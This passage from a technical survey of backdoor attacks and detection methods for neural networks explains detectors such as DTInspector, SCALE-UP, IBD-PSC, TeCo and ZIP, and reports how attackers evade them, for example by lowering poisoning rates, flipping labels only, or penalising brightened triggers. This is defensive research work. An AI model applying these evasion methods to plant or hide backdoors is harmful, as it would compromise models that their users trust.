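Neural Cleanse missed the attack with three target labels because its index depends on most labels being clean. DTInspector's index has the same limitation, and Wang and colleagues assume that only a minority of labels are targets. When three triggers shared a target label, Neural Cleanse recovered one of them, which was enough to make the model predict that label. DTInspector's patch covered all three, because it had to disrupt every trigger to change the model's predictions for nearly all the pictures it had classified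 with high confidence.

Two other detectors, ULP and MNTD, learn to recognise backdoored models from examples. Both missed the attack with three targets. They also missed backdoors triggered by either of two coloured squares that weren't in their examples, while DTInspector detected both of those backdoors.

To check whether the patch was necessary, Wang and colleagues compared the two groups of pictures directly. For each label, they averaged the model's internal features over the 50 most and the 50 least confident pictures, measured the difference between the averages, and calculated an anomaly index. This version flagged the clean CIFAR-10 model, with an index of 6.95, and the clean traffic-sign model, whose index of 27.36 was higher than the backdoored traffic-sign model's 13.47. It also missed the wave trigger on ImageNet.

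They also tried STRIP, a test designed for single inputs while a model is in use, on the training data. It flagged 163 pictures in clean CIFAR-10. After they added 250 poisoned samples, it flagged 225 pictures, 160 of them poisoned and 65 clean. Without the true labels, a defender would have struggled to tell from these counts which dataset was poisoned.

### Attacks that hide in the confidence scores

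An attacker who knows about DTInspector could try to make the model less confident. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the poisoning rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures | ASR | Index | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,500 | 96.34% | 199.65 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 50 | 77.71% | 32.04 | Yes |
| 0.07% | 35 | 72.25% | 4.17 | Yes |
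| 0.06% | 30 | 66.37% | 0.00 | No |
| 0.05% | 25 | 57.35% | 0.00 | No |

The sample size may help to explain the cutoff. With only 30 poisoned pictures in the dataset, at least 20 of the 50 pictures the model is most confident about must be clean. A patch that changes 95% of the 50 has to work on most of those clean pictures, so it should also work on the pictures the model is least confident about. A smaller sample might therefore detect lower poisoning rates, but Wang and colleagues tried only larger samples, of up to 2,000 pictures, and detected poisoning at a 5% rate with all of them.

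They argue that a backdoor with an ASR below 70% isn't very effective. But a trigger that works two times out of three could still do considerable harm, depending on the attacker's aim.

Lowering the poisoning rate reduces the model's confidence only crudely. An attacker can reduce it more directly by adding the trigger to some pictures from outside the target class and leaving their labels correct, so that the model learns that the trigger doesn't always determine the label. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested two attacks of this kind in *PSBD*. For every poisoned picture, the warping attack added two correctly labelled warped pictures, and Adaptive-Blend added one correctly labelled picture with its trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 95.5% for the warping attack and 87.1% for Adaptive-Blend.

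Li and colleagues measured how much the model's confidence in a training picture varied when they randomly switched off neurons (dropout). They expected it to vary less for poisoned pictures than for clean ones, and it did for most attacks. For the warping attack, however, it sometimes varied as much or more, and for Adaptive-Blend it varied slightly more. Stable confidence isn't the same as high confidence, but these results make it doubtful that every effective poisoning attack produces the high confidence DTInspector relies on. Wang and colleagues tested attacks that poison only pictures from the target class and keep their labels, but none that also add the trigger to correctly labelled pictures from other classes.

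Li and colleagues found a stronger signal by raising the dropout rate, the share of neurons switched off, until about 80% of clean pictures changed label. On CIFAR-10, most of these pictures moved to the target label, while poisoned ones kept that label. Their detector, PSBD, measures how far confidence in the original label falls under dropout and flags the pictures where it falls least. It caught at least 98% of poisoned samples for each of seven attacks on CIFAR-10, but also flagged 10% to 18% of clean pictures. STRIP caught all the samples with patch triggers but only 5% of the warped ones.

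The opposite problem is that a model can be very confident about a clean class with distinctive features. The penalty from Yang and colleagues addresses this problem. They also introduce an attack meant to work on only some classes, which adds correctly labelled pictures from the remaining classes, with the trigger on them, to the training data. This attack was harder for a wide range of detectors to find than a standard one.

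Another attack, FLIP, leaves no trigger in the training data. Dey and Islam (2026) explain in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* that the attacker first trains models on an ordinary poisoned dataset and records how their weights change. The attacker then works out which labels to change in the clean dataset so that training on it has nearly the same effect. When the attacker changed 3% of CIFAR-10's labels and none of its pictures, the model assigned the target label to 99.7% of triggered pictures from the chosen class.

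DTInspector's patch would have no trigger to break in such a dataset. Dey and Islam didn't test DTInspector, but they showed that a poisoned model can be unreliable for checking its own training data. They checked whether each picture's label matched those of the pictures with the most similar features. In an attack that made the model classify dogs as cats, this check had an AUROC of 0.546 with the poisoned model's features, barely better than guessing. It reached 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never used the dataset's labels. Features from the same network trained on correct labels gave 0.995, so the poisoned model's features failed because it had learned to fit the false labels.

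### Deleting the poisoned samples and retraining

A defender with the training data can also try to remove the poisoned pictures. Wang and colleagues stamped DTInspector's patch on every training picture with the flagged label, deleted those whose predicted label changed, and retrained the model on the rest.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | CA before | CA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch, CIFAR-10 | 96.34% | 7.66% | 85.05% | 84.65% |
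| Trojan Attack trigger, PubFig | 98.25% | 14.25% | 79.75% | 81.25% |
| Waves, ImageNet | 97.75% | 0.02% | 77.00% | 82.88% |
| Reflection, traffic signs | 99.98% | 0.11% | 98.07% | 97.92% |
| Three triggers, one target, CIFAR-10 | 96.05% | 9.23% | 84.53% | 84.40% |
| Three triggers, three targets, CIFAR-10 | 98.21% | 7.06% | 84.26% | 70.05% |

Clean accuracy fell sharply only for the attack with three targets. The defender has to repeat the deletion for each target label, which leaves a much smaller training set, and Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to this. They suggest restoring some of the suspicious pictures instead of deleting them.

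The remaining ASR may include ordinary classification errors. Models that Dey and Islam trained on correct labels still classified 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of truck images with the trigger as deer. Wang and colleagues give no such baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the 7.66% is due to the backdoor.

Dey and Islam also found that better detection doesn't always make the retrained model safer. They compared Confident Learning with their own check, which measures how closely each picture resembles the average for its labelled class. Confident Learning had the higher AUROC on two of four pairs of classes. On one of these, dogs and cats, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often after retraining with Confident Learning as it did with their own check.

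A defender who controls training can use confidence without first deciding whether there is a backdoor. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, rank training pictures by the loss

C · (1 − p)

where p is the model's confidence in the given label and C is a constant. They found that most of the samples with the lowest loss were poisoned, but some clean pictures had similar values, so no fixed threshold could separate the two.

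The HARVEY method trains a model to be better at recognising the backdoor than at the ordinary task. It starts with the half of the dataset that has the lowest loss, trains a new model on those pictures, and makes that model unlearn the others. It then ranks the whole dataset again with the new model and repeats the process. After about ten rounds, the separation is stable, but many clean pictures from the target class are still among the suspects. HARVEY recovers them using the model from the first round, which still recognises some ordinary features. It then trains the final model on all the pictures judged clean.

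HARVEY reduced the ASR to below 2% for all six attacks tested, including a patch, a blended trigger and a warp, with little loss of clean accuracy. Most of these attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, which gave HARVEY many more examples to learn the backdoor from than it would have at the rates below 0.1% where DTInspector performed poorly.

### Working without the weights or the training data

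Popovic and colleagues distinguish detectors that need the entire training dataset from those that need white-box access. DTInspector needs both, so adapting it for someone with fewer resources would take more than one change.

A company might supply its own training data to an outside firm and then have only score access to the finished model. It could rank its training pictures by confidence, using one query per picture, but it would have to estimate the gradients for the patch search, perhaps with the method used in B3D. Applying B3D's 100 random candidates to the 50 most confident pictures would take 5,000 queries per step for each label, or 50,000 per step for ten labels. Measuring the transfer ratio afterward would take only 50 more queries per label. Nobody has shown that this approach would be as accurate as DTInspector with real gradients.

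If the company could see only the model's labels, it couldn't rank its pictures by confidence directly. It could add noise to each picture several times and count how often the label stayed the same, but this would require several times as many queries and would measure stability instead of confidence.

Missing training data is harder to replace, because DTInspector needs poisoned samples among the most confident pictures and a clean set has none. A defender with the model's weights can instead use MMBD, which Yang and colleagues describe and build on. MMBD needs no pictures. For each label, it searches for an artificial input that maximises the margin between that label's score and the highest score of any other label, then flags labels with unusually large margins. A clean class with distinctive features can also have a large margin.

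Users of language models may be able to see high confidence directly in the output. *ConfGuard* (2025) tracks the probability of each token as the model generates it and raises an alarm when more than ten in a row exceed 99%. It doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data.

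## SCALE-UP and other tests of a single input

DTInspector looks for poisoned samples in a whole training set. Someone using a deployed model usually has only one picture to check at a time, but they can alter copies of it and see how the predictions change. If a trigger decides the label regardless of what else the picture shows, the label should stay the same under changes that would alter an ordinary prediction.

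### Overlaying other pictures

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, blend the incoming picture with each of 100 randomly chosen clean pictures. For each blended copy, they take the model's probabilities and calculate the entropy

−(p₁ · log₂ p₁ + … + pₘ · log₂ pₘ)

where m is the number of classes. A copy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of about 1.49, and one with 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.08. STRIP averages the entropy over all the copies and flags the picture if the average is low.

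In one of their examples, a white square makes the model classify any handwritten digit as a 7. When they blended a clean 8 with other digits, the prediction changed from blend to blend, but when the 8 carried the square, the model classified every blend as a 7.

The formula doesn't measure whether the copies get the same label. Four copies confidently classified as 3, 5, 0 and 7 would score as low as four copies all confidently classified as 7. STRIP works because the model usually has low confidence in its prediction for a blend of two clean pictures.

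The defender can set the threshold using only clean pictures, by measuring their entropy and choosing a value that only 1% of them fall below. At that setting, STRIP caught every triggered picture on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and missed 1.85% of the handwritten digits with a square trigger. It also caught a trigger made of a faint Hello Kitty pattern covering the whole picture. Ten overlays were enough for traffic signs, and checking a sign took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

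TrojDef (2022) adds random noise to the input, instead of overlaying other pictures as STRIP does, and tracks the model's confidence. Both methods need access to the model's scores. STRIP also assumes that the trigger works on any picture. Gao and colleagues excluded triggers that work only on certain classes from their threat model, and overlaying a picture from another class can stop such a trigger from working.

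### Multiplying the pixels

SCALE-UP needs only labels. (Its first author, Junfeng Guo, also led the work on AEVA.) Guo and colleagues multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, which makes five increasingly bright copies, and cap any value that exceeds the maximum. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label:

SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which C(n · x) = C(x)) / (number of factors)

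where C(x) is the predicted label and SPC stands for scaled prediction consistency. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a sign of a trigger.

A toy classifier shows how this works. It labels pictures of four grey pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The backdoor is a rule that labels a picture "speed limit" if the third pixel is more than 200 brighter than the fourth. Otherwise, the label is "stop" if the second pixel is at least 30 brighter than the first, and "yield" if it isn't. The attacker's trigger sets the third pixel to white and the fourth to black.

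| Factor | Clean picture | Label | Same picture with trigger | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 90, 50, 60 | Stop | 40, 90, 255, 0 | Speed limit |
| 3 | 120, 255, 150, 180 | Stop | 120, 255, 255, 0 | Speed limit |
| 5 | 200, 255, 250, 255 | Stop | 200, 255, 255, 0 | Speed limit |
| 7 | 255, 255, 255, 255 | Yield | 255, 255, 255, 0 | Speed limit |
| 9 | 255, 255, 255, 255 | Yield | 255, 255, 255, 0 | Speed limit |
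| 11 | 255, 255, 255, 255 | Yield | 255, 255, 255, 0 | Speed limit |

Multiplying 90 by 3 gives 270, which the cap reduces to 255. By factor 7, the whole clean picture is white, so its first two pixels no longer differ. Two of the five copies keep the label, so the clean picture scores 0.4. The trigger's pixels are already fully black or fully white, so multiplication doesn't change them and the triggered picture scores 1. Any threshold from 0.4 to just below 1 separates the two pictures.

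Clean pictures of some classes keep their labels more often than those of others. A second version of SCALE-UP corrects for this by calculating the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores of clean examples from each class, with 100 examples per class in the main tests. It then adjusts a new picture's score using the values for its predicted class. The paper prints the adjusted score as SPC − μ/σ, whereas the usual standardised score is (SPC − μ)/σ. If one class has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has 0.2 and 0.05, then μ/σ is 4 for both. The printed formula would therefore adjust a score of 0.8 to the same value in both classes, although 0.8 is average for the first and extreme for the second. Guo and colleagues say they balance the two terms automatically, but they give no formula for this in the main text.

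### Why a scaled trigger might keep its effect

Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem. It replaces the neural network with a weighted vote, in which each training picture votes for its own label with weight

e^(−2γd²)

where d is its distance from the new picture and γ is a positive constant. Nearby training pictures therefore count for much more than distant ones. The theorem says that as the number of poisoned training pictures approaches the number of clean ones, a triggered picture multiplied by any n ≥ 1 still gets the target label.

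The proof compares a poisoned training picture with its clean original. These differ only where the trigger is, so only that area decides which of them is closer to the scaled picture. For a single pixel there, the scaled picture has the value n · t, the poisoned one has t, and the clean one has some other value u. Writing δ for t − u, the clean picture's squared distance exceeds the poisoned picture's by

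(n · t − u)² − (n · t − t)² = δ² + 2(n − 1) · δ · t

The first term on the right is never negative. If the second averages to zero, as Guo and colleagues assume, the poisoned picture is closer and the target label gets at least half of the vote.

The assumption holds for a black or white trigger but can fail for a grey one on a bright background. Suppose the trigger pixel t is 0.4 and the clean pixel u is 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scaling factor n is 3. The scaled trigger pixel is 1.2, which is 0.3 from the clean pixel and 0.8 from the poisoned one, so the clean picture is closer.

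The theorem also doesn't closely match the actual test. It requires about half of the training data to be poisoned, compared with 5 to 10% in the experiments, and it ignores the cap on pixel values. It covers patches and blended patterns but not warps, and it applies only to triggered pictures, while the test also depends on clean pictures changing their labels. The support for SCALE-UP is therefore mainly experimental.

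### Results for SCALE-UP

Guo and colleagues tested SCALE-UP against six attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, all with an ASR of at least about 97%. The table gives the AUROC of STRIP and of the SCALE-UP version that uses no clean data.

| Trigger | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.936 |
| Patch, added only to target-class pictures | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.904 |
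| Patch that varies in place and appearance | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.939 |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | 0.671 | 0.816 | 0.763 |
| Warp | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.943 |
| Faint pattern made for each picture (ISSBA) | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| Average | 0.758 | 0.928 | 0.905 |

STRIP does no better than guessing on the last two triggers. SCALE-UP detects both with less information, since it has no access to probabilities. Clean examples raise its averages only slightly, to 0.933 and 0.909.

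Brightening itself seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with increasing amounts of random noise, the average on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.724, and the test could no longer detect the warp or ISSBA.

SCALE-UP took about 5% longer than an ordinary prediction when all the copies ran in one batch on a graphics processor. The cost would increase more for someone who pays an online service per query, because each picture needs six queries instead of one.

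An attacker who controls training can evade the test by penalising the model whenever a brightened triggered picture gets the target label. This reduced the AUROC to 0.467 for a patch attack on CIFAR-10. It also made the trigger fragile, so a little random noise often stopped it from working. A defender who expected this attack could add noise to every picture, but this second defence would lower clean accuracy.

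Guo and colleagues acknowledge that SCALE-UP can fail on simple tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits and traffic signs. They suspect that models learn such uniform clean pictures so thoroughly that brightening them doesn't change the predicted labels either.

### What the cap does to a picture

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes two further problems caused by the cap on pixel values. One is that a clean picture made up of black and white pixels doesn't change when multiplied. In the toy example, the clean picture 0, 255, 0, 0 is classified as a stop sign at every factor, so it scores 1 and causes a false alarm.

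The cap can also erase a trigger. If the attacker stamps only the white pixel, next to a dark pixel of the original picture with a value of 40, the difference is 215, which activates the backdoor. At factor 3 the two pixels become 255 and 120, a difference of 135, and at factor 7 both are white. If the first two pixels are 40 and 90 as before, no copy keeps the "speed limit" label, so the triggered picture scores 0, below the clean one.

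Real pictures lose detail quickly in the same way. Multiplying pixel values by 3 turns every value of 85 or more into 255, and multiplying by 11 does so for every value of 24 or more.

Hou and colleagues reran SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks and measured false alarms separately for the target class. SCALE-UP flagged 54% to 94% of clean pictures in that class and 19% to 29% of those in other classes. This may be because a backdoored model tends to give washed-out pictures the target label, so a clean picture that already has this label keeps it. If the attacker's target were "speed limit", the defence would reject most genuine speed limit signs.

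### Scaling the model instead of the picture

Hou and colleagues multiply model parameters instead of pixel values, because parameters have no upper limit. Their method, IBD-PSC, changes the batch normalisation layers that many image classifiers contain. Such a layer standardises the mean and spread of its inputs, then multiplies them by a learned number γ and adds another, β. IBD-PSC multiplies both γ and β by 1.5 in several of the model's last batch normalisation layers.

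To decide how many layers to change, the defender alters them one at a time, starting from the last, until the model misclassifies more than 60% of a small clean set (100 pictures in the tests). The defender then makes five versions of the model, each with one more altered layer than the one before. IBD-PSC averages the probability that these versions give to the original label, and flags the picture if the average is above 0.9.

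Hou and colleagues support this with a theorem that if the activations become large enough, the model gives every input the target label. Clean pictures from other classes would then change labels, while triggered pictures would keep theirs. Clean pictures from the target class would also keep their label, so the theorem predicts false alarms for them. In tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10, however, confidence in the original label generally fell below the threshold for these pictures too. The altered models tended to assign them to harder-to-learn classes over easier ones. Hou and colleagues call this unexpected and leave it to future work.

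The main comparison covers seven attacks on each of three datasets. IBD-PSC had an AUROC of at least 0.94 in all 21 cases. On the ImageNet subset, SCALE-UP's AUROC ranged from 0.322 for an input-aware trigger to 0.967 for a patch. In the false-alarm test on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC flagged 0.6% to 10% of clean pictures outside the target class. Within the target class, it flagged below 19% of clean pictures for seven of the eight attacks, but 69% for the warp.

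IBD-PSC was also hard to evade. When Hou and colleagues trained backdoored models to classify clean pictures correctly even with scaled parameters, its AUROC stayed above 0.9 in all but one test, where it fell to 0.819. They attribute this robustness to the fact that the layers scaled during the attacker's training usually differ from those scaled in the defender's check.

The improvement depends on white-box access, so IBD-PSC can't replace SCALE-UP for someone who rents a model.

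### Comparing kinds of damage

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes TeCo, which needs only the model's predicted labels and no clean images. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and compression, to the input image, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and a high score indicates a trigger.

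The reasoning is that a clean picture's predicted label changes at similar levels of most kinds of corruption, while a trigger may survive high levels of some kinds and stop working at low levels of others. With only five corruptions, a clean picture's label might change at levels 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2, a standard deviation of 0.63. A triggered picture might give 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, a standard deviation of 2.23.

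TeCo therefore flags inputs with uneven robustness, whereas STRIP and SCALE-UP flag inputs with high robustness. If a trigger survived every corruption at every level, all fifteen values would be 6 and their standard deviation would be zero, so TeCo would not flag the input.

TeCo's average AUROC was 0.943 across seven attacks, five datasets and several networks. Choosing a threshold is difficult, however, and with a fixed threshold of 1, which requires no data, TeCo was correct about 79% of the time. Checking one picture can take up to 75 queries, plus one for the original label.

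Liu and colleagues tried to evade TeCo by training models to respond to corruption the same way with and without the trigger. For a patch attack on CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC from 0.911 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but it also seriously damaged the attack. For an attack that uses a faint pattern made for each picture, one setting lowered the AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591 and left the attack usable, with the ASR falling only from 97% to 92% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%. The same setting didn't work on traffic signs or CIFAR-100, where TeCo's AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

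### Triggers that break too easily

*BBCaL* uses only predicted labels and treats both unusually high and unusually low robustness as suspicious. It starts from a causal account in which the label of a clean picture depends on the object and background, while that of a triggered picture depends mainly on a link between trigger and target label that the attacker created during training.

A trigger that works on any picture should still work after noise is added, so the predicted label should hold until the noise is very strong. If the attack makes a separate trigger for each picture, noise changes the picture so that the trigger no longer fits it, and the label should change almost at once. A clean picture should lose its label at a noise level between these two.

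*BBCaL* reports this pattern on CIFAR-10. As noise increased, accuracy on clean pictures fell steadily. Patch and blended triggers kept working throughout, while warping and ISSBA triggers stopped working after a small amount of noise. The supporting theorem, like SCALE-UP's, treats the network as a weighted vote of training pictures.

The detector makes seven copies of the picture with increasing noise and notes the first copy at which the label changes. It passes the picture if the change comes in the middle of the range and flags it if the change comes very early or very late. The label might change at the fourth copy for a clean picture, at the second for a warped one, and not at all for one with a patch.

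Over nine attacks, *BBCaL* averaged an AUROC of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on both traffic signs and an ImageNet subset. In the same tests, SCALE-UP averaged 0.70, 0.67 and 0.64, and STRIP averaged 0.75, 0.69 and 0.66. *BBCaL*'s false-alarm rate is less impressive. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, it caught all the triggered pictures, but only 85% of the pictures it flagged were triggered. If the test set contained equal numbers of triggered and clean pictures, as is usual, it wrongly flagged about 18% of the clean ones.

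The table compares what each test requires.

| Test | Output needed | Clean pictures | Altered copies per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Probabilities | Yes, for overlays and threshold | 10 to 100 |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | None, or about 100 per class | 5 |
| IBD-PSC | Weights | 100 | None, but 5 altered models |
| TeCo | Labels | None | Up to 75 |
| BBCaL | Labels | None | 7 |

"None" doesn't account for choosing the threshold. A defender with no clean pictures has to use one that someone else chose on other models, and can't measure the false-alarm rate.

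### How far the papers disagree

Several of these papers reran the same tests against the same attacks on CIFAR-10, and the AUROCs vary widely.

| Test and trigger | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | *BBCaL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, patch | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.790 | 0.98 |
| STRIP, blended | – | 0.453 | 0.726 | 0.89 |
| STRIP, input-aware | – | 0.962 | 0.283 | – |
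| STRIP, warp | 0.475 | 0.469 | 0.395 | 0.46 |
| SCALE-UP, blended | – | 0.644 | – | 0.56 |
| SCALE-UP, warp | 0.918 | 0.672 | – | 0.78 |
| TeCo, blended | – | 0.675 | 0.935 | – |
| TeCo, warp | – | 0.923 | 0.915 | – |

STRIP is nearly perfect on input-aware triggers in one paper and worse than guessing in another. The teams trained their own models with different networks and settings, and the results evidently depend on these details. For one of the triggers in the table, SCALE-UP and TeCo each have their best result in the paper that introduced them. STRIP consistently fails on warps, and SCALE-UP consistently does poorly on blended triggers. *BBCaL* suggests that brightening easily destroys a pattern spread over the whole picture.

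### Newer models and attacks

In tests from 2026, STRIP still catches conspicuous patches at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but it catches little else. The label-only tests still catch many triggered pictures, but their false-alarm rates would make them hard to use.

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran TeCo and SCALE-UP on vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares and weigh them with "attention heads". All three attacks in the table use patches that the attacker optimised for the model.

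| Attack | Caught by TeCo | TeCo's false alarms | Caught by SCALE-UP | SCALE-UP's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 78% | 62% | 89% | 31% |
| TrojViT | 55% | 52% | 85% | 42% |
| BadCLIP | 99% | 40% | 92% | 65% |

SCALE-UP has the lowest false-alarm rate here, at 31%. In the tests, 5% of the pictures had a trigger, so out of 1,000 inputs SCALE-UP would catch 44 of the 50 with a trigger and also flag about 291 clean ones. TeCo is barely better than guessing on TrojViT.

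Huang and colleagues' own detector uses the attention weights, so it needs access to the model's internals. It flags an image if the attention heads all focus on the same spot or differ unusually in how narrowly they focus. With thresholds set on 128 clean images from an unrelated dataset, it caught every triggered image on BadCLIP and flagged 0.17% of clean ones.

Uneven class sizes also cause false alarms. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) used SCALE-UP to screen training pictures of handwritten digits for a patch trigger. When the largest class was twice the size of the others, SCALE-UP caught 98.9% of poisoned samples and flagged 17.5% of clean ones. At a ratio of 100 to 1, it caught all the poisoned samples but flagged 84.3% of the clean ones. At 200 to 1, it flagged almost nothing, poisoned or clean. Their alternative adds random noise and measures the average change in the class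 probability that changes most, so it needs access to class probabilities. It also needs a clean set for calibration.

A defender can't always lower SCALE-UP's false-alarm rate and still detect attacks, because with five copies its score can take only six values. *IDEA* (2026) tested agents that operate computers through the screen, and set each detector's threshold to flag at most 1% of clean steps. For SCALE-UP, that threshold was the highest possible score, so the detector never raised an alarm. STRIP caught 93.7% of steps with a patch trigger, at a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, but no more than 16.9% of steps with any other kind of trigger.

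Some tests fail on models that process their input differently. Wang and colleagues found that, on speech models, SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.50 for all seven attacks. Speech models usually adjust each recording to a standard volume first, which cancels SCALE-UP's amplification. STRIP still reached almost 1.00 on two attacks that add the same sound to every recording. TeCo averaged 0.23 because robustness generally varied less across types of corruption for triggered recordings than for clean ones, the reverse of the pattern TeCo relies on.

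STRIP also fails if its overlay hides the trigger. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) attacks spiking neural networks, which process streams of timed events, by changing only when the events occur. At a 1% false-alarm rate, STRIP caught at most 2% of the triggered inputs in all but one case, where it caught 8%. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted STRIP and TeCo to models that label each pixel and found both ineffective.

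Recent papers rate IBD-PSC more highly than SCALE-UP. *TED++* (2025) names it as one of the two most effective recent defences and repeats the objection to SCALE-UP's cap on pixel values. For someone with only query access, a change of label may be more useful for locating a trigger than for rejecting an image. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses label changes to choose which regions to clean.

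## ZIP: blurring the trigger away and rebuilding the image

Zero-shot Image Purification (ZIP), which Shi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, cleans every picture before it reaches the model. It blurs the picture to break up any trigger, then uses an image generator to restore the lost detail. The user still gets an answer for every picture, whereas a test that flags suspicious pictures gives no answer for the ones it flags, including false alarms.

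Shi and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean that the defender has no clean or poisoned sample images and no knowledge of the attack. The defender doesn't need the model's weights or scores either, and sends only the one query that any user would send. But they need a pre-trained image generator and a computer that can run it.

ZIP doesn't determine whether a model is backdoored or a picture contains a trigger. Shi and colleagues didn't test it as a detector, but a defender could use it as one by submitting both the original and the cleaned picture and checking whether the label changes. On CIFAR-10, cleaning moved about 94% of triggered pictures off the target label, so this check would catch about that share. It would also raise a false alarm for at least 5.4% of clean pictures, because cleaning lowered clean accuracy by 5.4 percentage points.

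### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The image generator is a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise. Its developers take photographs and add random noise in many small steps until nothing else is left. After t steps, a photograph x₀ has become

xₜ = √sₜ · x₀ + √(1 − sₜ) · ε

where ε is the noise and sₜ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The network learns to predict ε from the noisy picture. With its prediction εₜ, the original can be estimated as

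(xₜ − √(1 − sₜ) · εₜ) / √sₜ

Suppose a pixel has value 0.5, the noise is 1 and sₜ is 0.64. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the network predicts the noise perfectly, the estimate is (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If it predicts 0.9, the estimate is 0.575.

The model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise, then repeatedly predicting the noise and removing a little of it. The result looks like the model's training photographs. Shi and colleagues expect this to work against triggers because faces, cars and buildings are common in those photographs and small squares of random colours are not, so the model should restore a car but leave out the square.

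Without guidance, though, the model would produce some plausible picture, not the one the user submitted. ZIP uses the blurred picture as the guide.

### What a blur keeps

ZIP blurs by average pooling, which divides the picture into square blocks and replaces every pixel with the average of its block. If A is the operation that computes the averages and A† copies each average back to all the pixels in its block, any picture x splits into two parts:

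x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

Here, I is the operator that leaves a picture unchanged. The first part is the blurred picture, which lies in the range space. The second part is the detail that the blur removes. It lies in the null space, which means that blurring it gives zero.

Take a block of four pixels with values 100, 100, 100 and 220, where the trigger has added 120 to the last pixel of a plain grey area. The average is 130, so the split is

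(100, 100, 100, 220) = (130, 130, 130, 130) + (−30, −30, −30, +90)

ZIP keeps the averaged values of 130, discards the rest and has the diffusion model generate new detail. The average would have been 100 without the trigger, so a weakened trace of the trigger remains, as 30 extra units of brightness in every pixel instead of 120 in one.

The strength of this trace depends on the trigger's pattern. Random noise largely cancels out, because averaging four independent values halves their variation and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter. A smooth pattern hardly cancels at all. For example, a wave that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 98% of its height in blocks 2 pixels wide and 91% in blocks 4 pixels wide. The blur doesn't weaken a trigger that brightens the whole picture evenly.

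ZIP can also convert the picture to grayscale by averaging each pixel's red, green and blue values. A pixel with values 200, 80 and 50 becomes 110. The diffusion model then has to regenerate the colour. For CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues used both transformations and averaged the two guided pictures at every step.

### Rebuilding the picture around the blur

Write the incoming picture as x + p, where p is the trigger, if there is one. ZIP blurs it, starts the diffusion model from random noise, and repeats these steps:

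1. The network predicts the noise εₜ in the current picture xₜ.
2. ZIP replaces the block averages of xₜ with those of the incoming picture, adjusted to the current noise level.
3. The diffusion model removes a little noise, which gives the picture for the next round.

The second step is

x̂ₜ = √sₜ · A†A(x + p) + (I − A†A) · xₜ + √(1 − sₜ) · A†A εₜ

The first term is the blurred input, the second is the detail the diffusion model has generated so far, and the third adds the right amount of noise to the blurred part. The estimate of the finished picture therefore always has the same block averages as the input.

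These averages include the trigger's trace. Ideally, the step would also subtract √sₜ · A†Ap, but the defender doesn't know p, so ZIP omits this term. Shi and colleagues argue that the term is small because sₜ is small at first, triggers are usually faint compared with the picture, and blurring weakens them further. The first reason stops applying as the picture takes shape, because sₜ grows. In the four-pixel example, the omitted term is 30 · √sₜ, which is 3 when sₜ is 0.01 but 27 when sₜ is 0.81.

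### What the error bound covers

An error at one step could grow over the many that follow. Shi and colleagues prove a limit on this. They compare x̂ₜ with the picture that the ideal process would have reached plus the trigger's trace, and blur the difference to get δₜ. Its size satisfies

‖δₜ‖ ≤ [(1 − sₜ) · √(sₜ₊₁ / sₜ) / √(1 − sₜ₊₁)] · ‖A‖ · ‖ε′ₜ₊₁‖

where ε′ is the change that the trace causes in the predicted noise, and ‖A‖ is the most by which A can stretch a picture (1/2 for blocks of 2 by 2 pixels). The factor in square brackets is close to 1 at the start, when the picture is nearly all noise, so the bound is tight there only if ε′ is small. Shi and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but the lemma they cite shows only that ε′ follows a normal distribution, not that it is small.

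At the last step the factor is zero, which leads to a corollary about the finished picture:

x̂₀ = x₀ + A†Ap + δ′, with Aδ′ = 0

ZIP's output is the sum of the ideal clean image, the blurred trigger, and an error that averages zero in every block. Shi and colleagues conclude that ZIP weakens the trigger and preserves the image.

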